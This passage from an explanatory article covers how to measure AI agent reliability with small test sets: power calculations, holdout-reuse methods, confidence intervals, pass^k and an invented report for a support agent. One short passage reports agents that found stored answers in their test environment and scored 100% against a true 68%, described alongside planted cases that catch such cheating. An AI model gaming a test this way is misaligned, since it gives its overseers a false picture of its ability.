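Suppose tuning raises an agent's true pass rate from 65% to 75%, and the two versions get different results on a quarter of the cases: 17.5% go from fail to pass and 7.5% from pass to fail. The company runs both versions on the same held-out tickets. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (80% power), using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If g is the true gain and d is the share of results that differ, the number of cases it needs is about

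n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² ÷ g².

The term with 1.96 sets how big a difference must be before luck is an unlikely explanation. The term with 0.84 allows for the chance that the measured gain is below the true gain. With g = 0.10 and d = 0.25, the formula gives 194 tickets.

| True gain | Results that differ | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25% | 47 |
| 10 points | 25% | 194 |
| 10 points | 10% (all fixes) | 76 |
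| 5 points | 25% | 783 |
| 5 points | 10% | 312 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. Running the two versions on separate batches would also take more tickets, about 330 for each version to detect the 10-point gain.

### What a team with 60 cases can do

If an edit changes the results on a quarter of 60 test cases, a team has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 10-point gain. The true gain would have to be about 18 points for an 80% chance of detection. If the team tunes on 40 of the cases and holds out 20, its chance of detecting the 10-point gain falls to about 14%. Even an edit that breaks nothing would have to fix six of the 20 held-out cases for the improvement to be statistically significant.

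Repeated trials can help a lot when the agent is erratic. Suppose an edit permanently fixes 10% of tickets and breaks none, while another 15% of results change only because the agent behaves differently from run to run. With one trial per ticket, the team again needs 194 tickets. With five trials per ticket for each version, the random changes add only as much noise as if they affected 3% of results, and the team needs about 100 tickets. More trials could reduce that number further, but never below 76. The benefit is smaller for steadier agents. When Wahi reran unchanged sets, the result usually moved by at most one case.

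A team that uses an automatic optimiser can use each of 60 cases once as a held-out test. It divides them into three groups of 20 and runs the optimiser three times from scratch, each time tuning on two groups and testing on the third. The average gain on the held-out groups shows how well the optimiser's edits tend to carry over to cases it wasn't tuned on. The team can then run the optimiser a final time on all 60. Engineers who tune by hand can't use this method because they remember the tickets they have read and so can't start from scratch each time.

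### Thresholdout

If a team keeps going back to the same held-out cases, it can limit what it learns each time. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm for this called Thresholdout, which reveals the held-out score only when it disagrees with the tuning score:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of disagreements.
2. Score each new version on both the tuning set and the held-out set.
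3. If the scores differ by less than the threshold (with a little random noise added to it), report the tuning score.
4. Otherwise, report the held-out score with some random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop when the budget runs out.

If a developer's versions do equally well on both sets, the developer learns only that the scores agree. Dwork and colleagues tested this method, called Thresholdout, on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples with randomly assigned labels. An analyst picked 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true figure. In a second experiment, where 20 features weakly predicted the label, the analyst still found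 a good classifier using Thresholdout.

They also proved that, with high probability, every reported score is within a chosen tolerance of the true one until the budget runs out. The number of held-out cases required grows with the logarithm of the number of versions and, for large budgets, roughly with the square root of the budget. But the constants are so large that the theorem requires about 1.1 million cases for 20 versions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement. Thresholdout still worked in the experiment on noise, where the settings were too loose for the proof to cover.

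This method would not work on a very small set. With 20 tuning tickets and 20 held-out ones, chance alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a 4-point threshold would use up the budget almost immediately.

### The Ladder and its one-bit variant

Blum and Hardt's Ladder works as follows:

1. Choose a step size, such as 5 points.
2. Score each new version on the held-out cases.
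3. If it beats the best reported score by more than the step, report its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

A developer who submits many slightly different versions therefore learns nothing from small changes in score. The error in the best reported score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k versions and n cases, however the developer chooses the versions. For 20 versions and a 10-point step, the bound requires about 4,200 cases to guarantee an error below 20 points with 95% confidence.

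Blum and Hardt also give a rule that sets the step automatically. It compares the new version of the agent with the previous best case by case, and accepts an improvement only if it is larger than one standard error of the difference. With 40 cases and ten changed results, the new version would need a net gain of at least four cases. When they tried this rule on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition, the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's.

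In the one-bit variant that Bertran and colleagues used, the developer learns only whether each submission beat the previous best. The developer also sets limits, say 50 submissions and seven improvements, and the system stops when either is reached.

This makes it easy to count the versions that the process could have produced. The first submission always counts as an improvement. The other six improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, so there are about 14 million possible patterns. In general, for the j-th improvement out of T submissions, the number of patterns is N = C(T − 1, j − 1), the number of ways to choose j − 1 places from T − 1. The error is then at most

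ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the share of the failure probability given to that improvement. With 5,000 cases, this formula gives margins of 2.4 to 4.7 points.

### Pass-or-fail checks and budgets for test use

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a way to keep scientists from "confirming" false hypotheses by testing one after another on the same data. The scientist explores one part of the data freely but learns only whether each hypothesis passes a test on the other part, not its score or p-value. The scientist stops after a small number of passes, k. If a false hypothesis passes by luck with probability p, the chance of accepting any false one when testing up to s hypotheses is at most s^k × p.

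The method works because every answer until the first pass is "no", so the scientist would have proposed the same hypotheses whichever held-out data they had drawn. The ordinary union bound therefore applies, as if the scientist had written the whole list in advance.

For a support team, the hypothesis would be that a new version is better than the original. Suppose the team allows itself five checks on 20 held-out tickets and stops at the first pass. To keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5%, each check needs p ≤ 1%. A version that fixes seven tickets and breaks none passes (0.5⁷ is about 0.8%), but one that fixes six does not. The test is demanding, but an early version that removes a glaring fault might pass.

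Hubis and colleagues built a system called ease.ml/meter around a limited number of checks. Developers state in advance how many versions they will test, and the system calculates how many test cases that requires. Other people label those cases and keep them hidden from the developers. After each version, the developers get one of a few signals (five in the main design) showing roughly how far apart the validation and test scores are. Once they have tested the stated number of versions, the old test set becomes development data and the labellers prepare a new one. Testing eight versions with a margin of one point and 90% confidence takes about 80,000 labels, or 50,000 if the system shows only the largest gap so far.

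A small team can't match those numbers, but it can track its use of a held-out set in the same way. It can decide beforehand to use the set five times, log each use, and replace the set after the fifth.

### What these rules can do for 40 cases

None of these guarantees is useful with 40 cases. Even a single version written in advance has a margin of 21 points, and the one-bit variant's margins run from 27 to 53 points. The guarantees also assume that the developer learns nothing else about the held-out cases, so they no longer hold once the developer reads a transcript from one of those cases.

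Requiring a clear improvement can still help. In the support example, half of the 40 tickets had an even chance of passing on each run, so a useless edit would score higher than the original about 44% of the time. If the team requires a gain of at least four tickets, that chance falls to 13%. However, the team will also reject useful edits. An edit that really adds 5 points, or two tickets, would pass only about a third of the time.

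Bertran and colleagues' agents did no worse with one-bit feedback, but the agents had separate training data to learn from. An engineer needs to read the tuning tickets, so it makes more sense to limit feedback only from the held-out set.

### Fresh cases from production

Adding new cases from live use keeps a test set informative. *Fixing failures without overfitting* (@_rchaves_ and @andrewgardejoia, 2026), a guide from LangWatch, which sells software for testing agents, points out that the cases a team tunes on are in effect training data. It argues that a team can write a separate patch for each of ten cases but has to find general fixes for hundreds. That argument is sensible, and the harness experiments are loosely consistent with it, but the guide doesn't test it.

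Teams usually collect new cases from production failures. These are good for tuning but bad for measuring a gain, because the agent failed some of them by chance. In one run of the support agent, 14 of the 40 tickets fail on average, and ten of those are tickets it passes half the time. If the company made a new test set from the 14 failures and ran the same agent again, it would pass about five of them, raising its score from 0% to 36%. The company should therefore rerun the unchanged agent on the new cases, several times if possible, before it changes anything.

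Held-out cases should be a random sample of live requests, including ones the agent handled well. After each release, the team can move the old held-out cases into the tuning set, draw new ones, and run both the old and new versions of the agent on them.

### Finding rules that fit only the test cases

Searching the prompt and code for customer names, order numbers and copied sentences takes minutes. Wahi's system looks for ten or more consecutive words from a tuning case, and for identifiers that occur in just one case. It also rejects any patch that edits more than two instructions or adds more than one example, which slows the build-up of narrow rules.

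*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check on questions about a telecom network. The system rejects an edit if a model judge finds that it contains questions and answers from failed tuning cases, or if it adds more than five examples. Test accuracy was 86.9% with this check and 80.1% without it. The paper reports only one score for each version and removes both parts of the check together, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to chance or which part mattered.

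Searching for copied text will miss rules that are narrow but newly worded. The hearsay prompt that fixed seven cases and broke six contained almost no copied text. Wahi suggests asking where a rule came from. The 30-day refund limit is fine if it comes from the company's policy, but suspect if someone inferred it from three failed tickets.

The team can test a suspicious rule by removing it and rerunning the agent, as Ding and colleagues did with whole shortcuts. If the result changes only on the ticket that inspired the rule, the rule is probably too narrow to matter. If results change on many tickets, the rule may be useful, or it may exploit something that all the tickets share, and the team needs cases from another source to find out which.

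Wahi also plants cases that no agent can pass without cheating, so if an agent passes one, the team knows that something is wrong with the test. In one of the sets, agents had found stored answers in their environment and scored 100%, when their real score was 68%. The planted cases catch cheating but not ordinary overfitting.

The LangWatch guide recommends keeping the prompt as short as possible, and counts any deletion that leaves every test passing as an improvement. Long prompts often contain old patches, and TextReg's results suggest that controlling prompt length and narrow rules together helps when the task changes. But deleting instructions on this basis is risky with a small test set. If an instruction matters for one ticket in a hundred, there is a 67% chance that none of the 40 test cases needs it. The team should keep rules that come from its policies, even if no test depends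 on them.

### Separate regression tests

For regression testing, many teams keep a separate list of cases that the agent must continue to pass. The LangWatch guide suggests pairing each new rule with a nearby case where the rule should not apply. For example, if the prompt tells the agent to decline requests outside its job, one test should check that it still answers a customer who just says hello.

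Optimisers often propose harmful edits. Wahi's system rejected or reversed 13 edits over about 50 rounds. Six of those had passed a model's review but then lowered the tuning score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. *VACE* (2026) describes a method that alternates between training a model and revising its harness, and keeps only revisions that do well on validation cases. On average, this method scored higher on test tasks than a similar one that accepted every revision.

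*VERSE* (2026) describes optimisers that also rewrite their own tools and instructions as they work. Few of their draft edits fixed the failures they targeted, and the optimisers tended to add their own regression checks. An audit recorded which fixes held in later rounds. Without such checks, an optimiser filled its instructions with untested lessons, and no later version of the agent beat the first on validation.

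Random failures can make a strict regression test reject a harmless edit. If an agent passes each of 30 regression cases 98% of the time, at least one will fail by chance in 45% of runs. HarnessEvolve tolerates some random failures. It accepts an edit only if the agent does at least as well as before on the current batch of 40 cases and loses no more than one case on either of the two previous batches. For an agent as erratic as the support agent, a harmless edit would still fail the check on the earlier batches more than half the time. Rerunning the failed cases a few times before rejecting an edit takes little compute and avoids most of these false alarms.

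Engineers change the agent whenever a regression case fails, so regression cases are also tuning cases. A perfect score on them shows that old faults have not come back, but it doesn't estimate the pass rate on new tickets.

### When to reserve cases at all

A small team may learn more by writing new cases and reading every failure than by hiding a third of the cases it has, because engineers can't learn what to fix from tickets they can't see. A fault that affects 2% of tickets has a 70% chance of appearing at least once among 60 tickets. If the team holds out 20 of them, the chance that the fault appears in the other 40 is only 55%, and the 20 held-out tickets can confirm only very large gains. Meta-Harness gives a similar reason for tuning and scoring on the same 89 tasks.

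This argument is right early in development, when the agent has obvious faults and the team mainly wants to find them. A team doesn't need a held-out set to justify telling an agent to look up an order before promising a refund. The argument is also right when mistakes do little harm and a person checks every result, because users will soon report any problem to the team.

The argument is much weaker once someone plans to rely on the score, for example to decide whether the agent can issue refunds without approval. It is also weaker when an automatic optimiser does the editing, since it can try hundreds of versions and may keep a silly rule.

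A company with live customers often doesn't need to hold back any of its current tickets, because it can label new ones as they arrive and use those as held-out cases. It can tune on all 60 of its current tickets, stop editing, and then run the original and tuned versions on a random sample of tickets that arrived afterwards. Sixty new tickets would be enough to confirm a gain of about 18 points, and about 200 would confirm a gain of 10. A team that hasn't launched has no new tickets to use, so if it will have to defend its score, it should set some cases aside before anyone reads them.

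## Reporting an agent's reliability honestly

The support company now has to tell other people how good its agent is, and the usual way is to give a percentage. The tuned agent passed 82.5% of 40 tickets, with one trial each, and the company's engineers had been reading those tickets for weeks. Someone deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds needs to know this and how far 82.5% could be from the true pass rate.

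### Intervals for small samples

A method for 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method uses the normal approximation. For a score p̂ on n cases, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for tests of language models. For 33 passes out of 40, the interval is 71% to 94%.

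Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that textbook confidence intervals fail on small evaluation sets. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true pass rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 cases, the textbook 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer cases. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the cases, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

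The textbook method estimates the noise from the observed score, which is itself noisy. If an agent passes every case, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width at all. The Wilson interval instead includes every true pass rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the amount of noise that each of those rates would produce. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

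Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. For the support agent, which passed 33 out of 40, both give 68% to 91% when rounded to the nearest percentage point. Either takes a few lines of code with standard software.

The formula is valid only if the tickets are a random sample and the agent was not tuned on them. The agent was tuned on the support team's 40 tickets, which probably aren't a random sample either, so even 68% to 91% is too optimistic an estimate of how it would do on new tickets.

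If an agent's true pass rate is p, its chance of passing 40 out of 40 independent tickets is p⁴⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 92.8%, so an agent with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of about 7% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). At 10,000 tickets a month, that would be about 700 failures. For a perfect score on n tickets, the bound is approximately 3/n. To show with the same confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, the agent would have to pass 299 tickets in a row.

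### Comparing two versions case by case

The original agent's 26 passes have a Wilson interval of 50% to 78%, which overlaps the tuned agent's. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, though people often read them that way. Both versions ran on the same tickets, so the team should compare them ticket by ticket instead of checking for overlap.

Suppose the tuned agent fixed nine tickets and broke two, which gives the net gain of seven. The other 29 results did not change and say nothing about which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 11 changes would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The sign test gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to two, in either direction:

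2 × (1 + 11 + 55) ÷ 2¹¹ ≈ 0.065.

This is just above the usual 5% threshold. Miller's method for paired results, which uses the normal approximation, gives an interval of 2 to 33 points for the gain, which excludes zero. The two methods give different results because there are only 11 changes. The sign test is also conservative with so few, since the next more uneven split, ten to one, gives a p-value of 0.012.

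The 0.065 doesn't account for choosing the best of 20 edited versions. A simple correction multiplies it by 20, which takes it above 1 and leaves no evidence of improvement. To pass the 5% threshold after this correction, a version would have to fix ten tickets and break none. In the earlier winner's curse calculation, the chance of reaching 33 by luck was only 2.5%, even with 20 attempts, but that assumed the team knew the original agent's exact pass rate on every ticket, which it can't learn from one trial per ticket.

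Even the corrected test accounts only for chance, not for rules that the engineers fitted to these tickets. The company therefore waits until the team has stopped editing, then runs both versions on 60 new tickets. The original passes 36 (60%) and the tuned version passes 40 (67%). Ten tickets change from fail to pass and six from pass to fail, and a sign test on these changes gives p = 0.45. The gain is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +20.

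Reporting the fixed and broken tickets separately takes one line and is often more useful than reporting the net gain. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's experiments on following instructions, the tuned prompt fixed 12 test cases and broke two, giving a p-value of 0.013 on the sign test. The hearsay prompt fixed seven and broke six, which is no evidence of improvement by the same test.

### Tickets from the same customer

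All these calculations treat tickets as independent. If the 40 tickets came from ten customers with four each, the agent might do well on all of one customer's tickets and badly on all of another's. Grouping multiplies the variance of the score by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tickets per customer and ρ is the correlation between results for the same customer. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 40 tickets are worth only 16 independent ones. The Wilson interval for 82.5% would then run from about 58% to 94%.

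Miller found effects of this size in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points when he ignored the grouping and 1.34 when he allowed for it. He recommends a formula that estimates the correlation from the results. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also produces intervals that are too narrow on small sets. In their simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every size they tried.

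A small team can avoid the problem by drawing one ticket per customer for its held-out set. If it can't, it should report the number of customers as well as the number of tickets, and count customers instead of tickets in the sign test.

### More trials or more cases

Running each ticket several times makes a score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

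variance of the score = (variance between cases + variance within a case ÷ K) ÷ n,

where K is the number of trials per case. In the earlier example, the original agent always passed 16 tickets, always failed four and passed the other 20 half the time. The variance between cases is then 0.1025 and the average variance within a case is 0.125.

| Cases | Trials per case | Total runs | Standard error |
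|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.5 points |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 6.0 points |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 4.4 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 5.6 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.4 points |
| 40 | unlimited | unlimited | 5.1 points |

For the same number of runs, adding new cases helps more than repeating old ones. Teams still repeat old cases because someone has to write and label each new one, while another trial takes only computing time. Repeated trials are also the only way to find out which cases the agent passes by luck.

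A common mistake is to treat 40 tickets with three trials each as 120 independent results. That would give a standard error of 4.4 points instead of the correct 6.0. The team should average the three trials for each ticket, then calculate the standard error from the 40 averages.

The choice also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). More trials can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed. Generalized accuracy matters more to a company with new customers, and its interval is wider because it includes the effect of chance in which questions went into the test. NIST notes that two models can differ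 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### How much agents vary between runs

The support agent's run-to-run standard deviation of 5.6 points was invented, but measurements suggest it is realistic. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token). Each of the 12 combinations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. With 40 tasks instead of 500, the same agents would have standard deviations of about 2.5 to 6.4 points.

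Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, although in theory it should make a model produce the same output every time. Small numerical differences in how servers run a model can still change a token. On one task, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued its reasoning with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

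Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs. One model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at a temperature of zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to get steadier scores. A team should test its agent at the setting customers will get.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, given typical variation. That is correct for these 500 tasks, but the calculation doesn't account for chance in which tasks were chosen, so nine runs would not establish a 2-point improvement on new tasks.

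Variation between runs tends to come from a limited number of cases. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, a model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

An agent's average score over many tasks varies less between runs than its score on a single task. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports three rounds of runs for eight agents that speed up programs. An agent's result on a single task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. The top two agents and the last one kept their places in every round, while agents with similar scores swapped places. A single run can therefore be enough to tell a good agent from a bad one, but it is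 a poor way to choose between two versions of the same agent.

### Passing every time

Average success doesn't show whether an agent can be trusted with the same request twice, which is what pass^k (the chance that all k attempts at a case succeed) measures. Anthropic's figure of 42% for three attempts at a 75% pass rate is right only if every case has that pass rate. Agents with the same average can have very different values:

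| Pass rates of the cases | Average | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every case 75% | 75% | 42% |
| Half of cases 100%, half 50% | 75% | 56% |
| Three-quarters of cases 100%, the rest 0% | 75% | 75% |

Cubing the average pass rate underestimates pass^3 whenever cases differ in difficulty. The original support agent averages 65%, and 0.65³ is 27%. Its actual pass^3 is 46%, because the 16 easy tickets always pass three times in a row and each of the 20 uncertain ones does so one time in eight. The discrepancy is larger in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, where the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on average in one harness. Its pass^5 was 49.1%, while 0.635⁵ is 10%.

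The 27% figure (0.65³) is the chance that the agent handles all three of a customer's tickets if they are unrelated and chosen at random. A report should therefore make clear that pass^3 refers to three attempts at the same ticket.

Estimating pass^k takes at least k trials per case. If the agent passed c out of m trials on a case, the estimate for that case is

C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k),

the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial passed. The team then averages this over the cases. With three passes in five trials, one group of three out of ten contains only passes, so the estimate is 10%. Cubing the observed 60% would give 22%, which on average is too high with so few trials.

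### Other measures of reliability

An agent can pass the same tickets every day and still be unreliable in other ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines 12 measures for them.

Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task. One measure of consistency in results is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² across tasks, where p̂ is the agent's pass rate on a task. The squared term is 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one it passes half the time.

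Robustness is how well the agent copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded requests. If the support agent passed 65% of tickets in their original wording and 52% after rewording, its robustness score for rewording would be 52 ÷ 65 = 0.8.

Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and it includes both calibration and what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. An agent that reports 65% confidence on every ticket and passes 65% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which tickets a person should check. An agent with good discrimination is more confident on the tickets it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong, so a person can check the tickets with low confidence.

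The safety measure combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. A small test set can also easily miss such a disaster.

The study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA (research and file-handling tasks) and a set of airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Recent models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they were not clearly better at telling their successes from their failures. On the airline tasks, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

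Rabanser and colleagues found slow progress on consistency partly because of how they measure it. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, but if it improves enough to succeed half the time, its score falls to 0. Consistency is therefore meaningful only alongside the pass rate. With five runs, the measure is also biased upward, since a task with a true pass rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. They also used only one harness per benchmark, and a different harness could have produced different results.

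A support team doesn't need all 12 measures. Rewording each held-out ticket once and rerunning it would show whether the agent depends on particular phrases, which is a risk after 20 rounds of prompt edits. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability for agents that act on outside systems. This matters for refunds because the company may not be able to get the money back.

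### Errors in grading

None of these intervals accounts for grading mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key. Including the faulty tasks lowered accuracy and made agents look overconfident, because the agents were sometimes right when the key was wrong.

If the grader rejects a share a of real successes and accepts a share b of real failures, then

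true pass rate = (measured pass rate − b) ÷ (1 − a − b).

Suppose the support company's model judge rejects 5% of successes and accepts 20% of failures. The tuned agent's 67% on new tickets then corresponds to a true rate of about 62%. If these error rates are the same for both versions, the true gain would be 9 points instead of the measured 7. But tuning can make an agent produce more wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepted 30% of the tuned agent's failures and 20% of the original's, the true gain would be only 3 points.

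To estimate a and b, someone who doesn't know the judge's verdicts can grade a random sample of the tickets it passed and failed, for both versions of the agent. This takes a few hours and gives only rough estimates. Even if the person and the judge agree on 30 tickets out of 30, the judge could still be wrong about 10% of the time. Anthropic's guide also suggests checking that two experts working separately reach the same verdict on each case. If they don't, the case needs rewriting.

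### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. The guide is voluntary and, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is meant for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including companies that deploy them.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the draft's section on reporting, which calls for evaluators to analyse statistical uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers, who include Rabanser's group, want NIST to add repeated runs, the spread of results on each task and the severity of the worst failures. They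 also want evaluators to state with each claim whether a person will check the agent's work, because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be a good assistant but unfit to act alone. The researchers are recommending their own measures, but stating whether a person will check the work is sensible whichever measures a company uses.

Other official documents offer less guidance on reporting. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes tests of agents from its scope but notes that many of its practices also apply to them. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a second NIST draft in August, which sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments of agents and other kinds of AI.

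### A one-page report

The support company can fit what it knows on one page. The invented report below uses 95% intervals, and every test ran one trial per ticket.

| Item | Support agent |
|---|---|
| Use | Answers tickets and proposes refunds, which a person approves |
| Population covered | Written tickets in English from one retailer's customers, October 2026; no voice calls or other retailers |
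| Model and date | Supplier's version of 1 September 2026 for both agents; tested on 3 November 2026 |
| Tuning cases | 40, written by engineers from old tickets; number of customers unknown |
| Held-out cases | 60, drawn at random from tickets that arrived after the last edit, one per customer |
| Versions tried | 21, including the original; the team kept the one with the best tuning score |
| Who saw which cases | Engineers read the tuning transcripts throughout; nobody editing the agent saw a held-out ticket |
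| Tuning score | Original 26 of 40, or 65% (50% to 78%); tuned 33 of 40, or 82.5% (68% to 91%); the intervals ignore tuning and selection |
| Held-out score | Original 36 of 60, or 60% (47% to 71%); tuned 40 of 60, or 67% (54% to 77%) |
| Held-out gain | 7 points (−6 to +20) |
| Changed results | Tuning: 9 fixed, 2 broken; held-out: 10 fixed, 6 broken, of which 4 were account changes |
| Serious errors | No refunds to the wrong account in 60 held-out tickets; the true rate could be as high as 5% |
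| Repeated success (pass^3) | Unknown |
| Cost | 1.4 times as many tokens per ticket as the original; gain over the original with an equal computing budget unknown |
| Grader accuracy | Unknown; nobody has checked the model judge against a person |

If the company has room for only one number, it should use the tuned agent's held-out score of 67%, with its interval. The report should include the tuning score of 82.5% so readers can see how much it overstated the agent's performance, but using that score in an advertisement would be misleading.

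The company could fill in most of the unknown entries within a few days. It should first check the judge on a sample of tickets, because every score in the table depends on the judge. Two more trials of each held-out ticket, for both versions, would take 240 runs and give a first estimate of pass^3. The four broken account changes are also worth examining before release, though the next report will then need new tickets to replace the ones examined.
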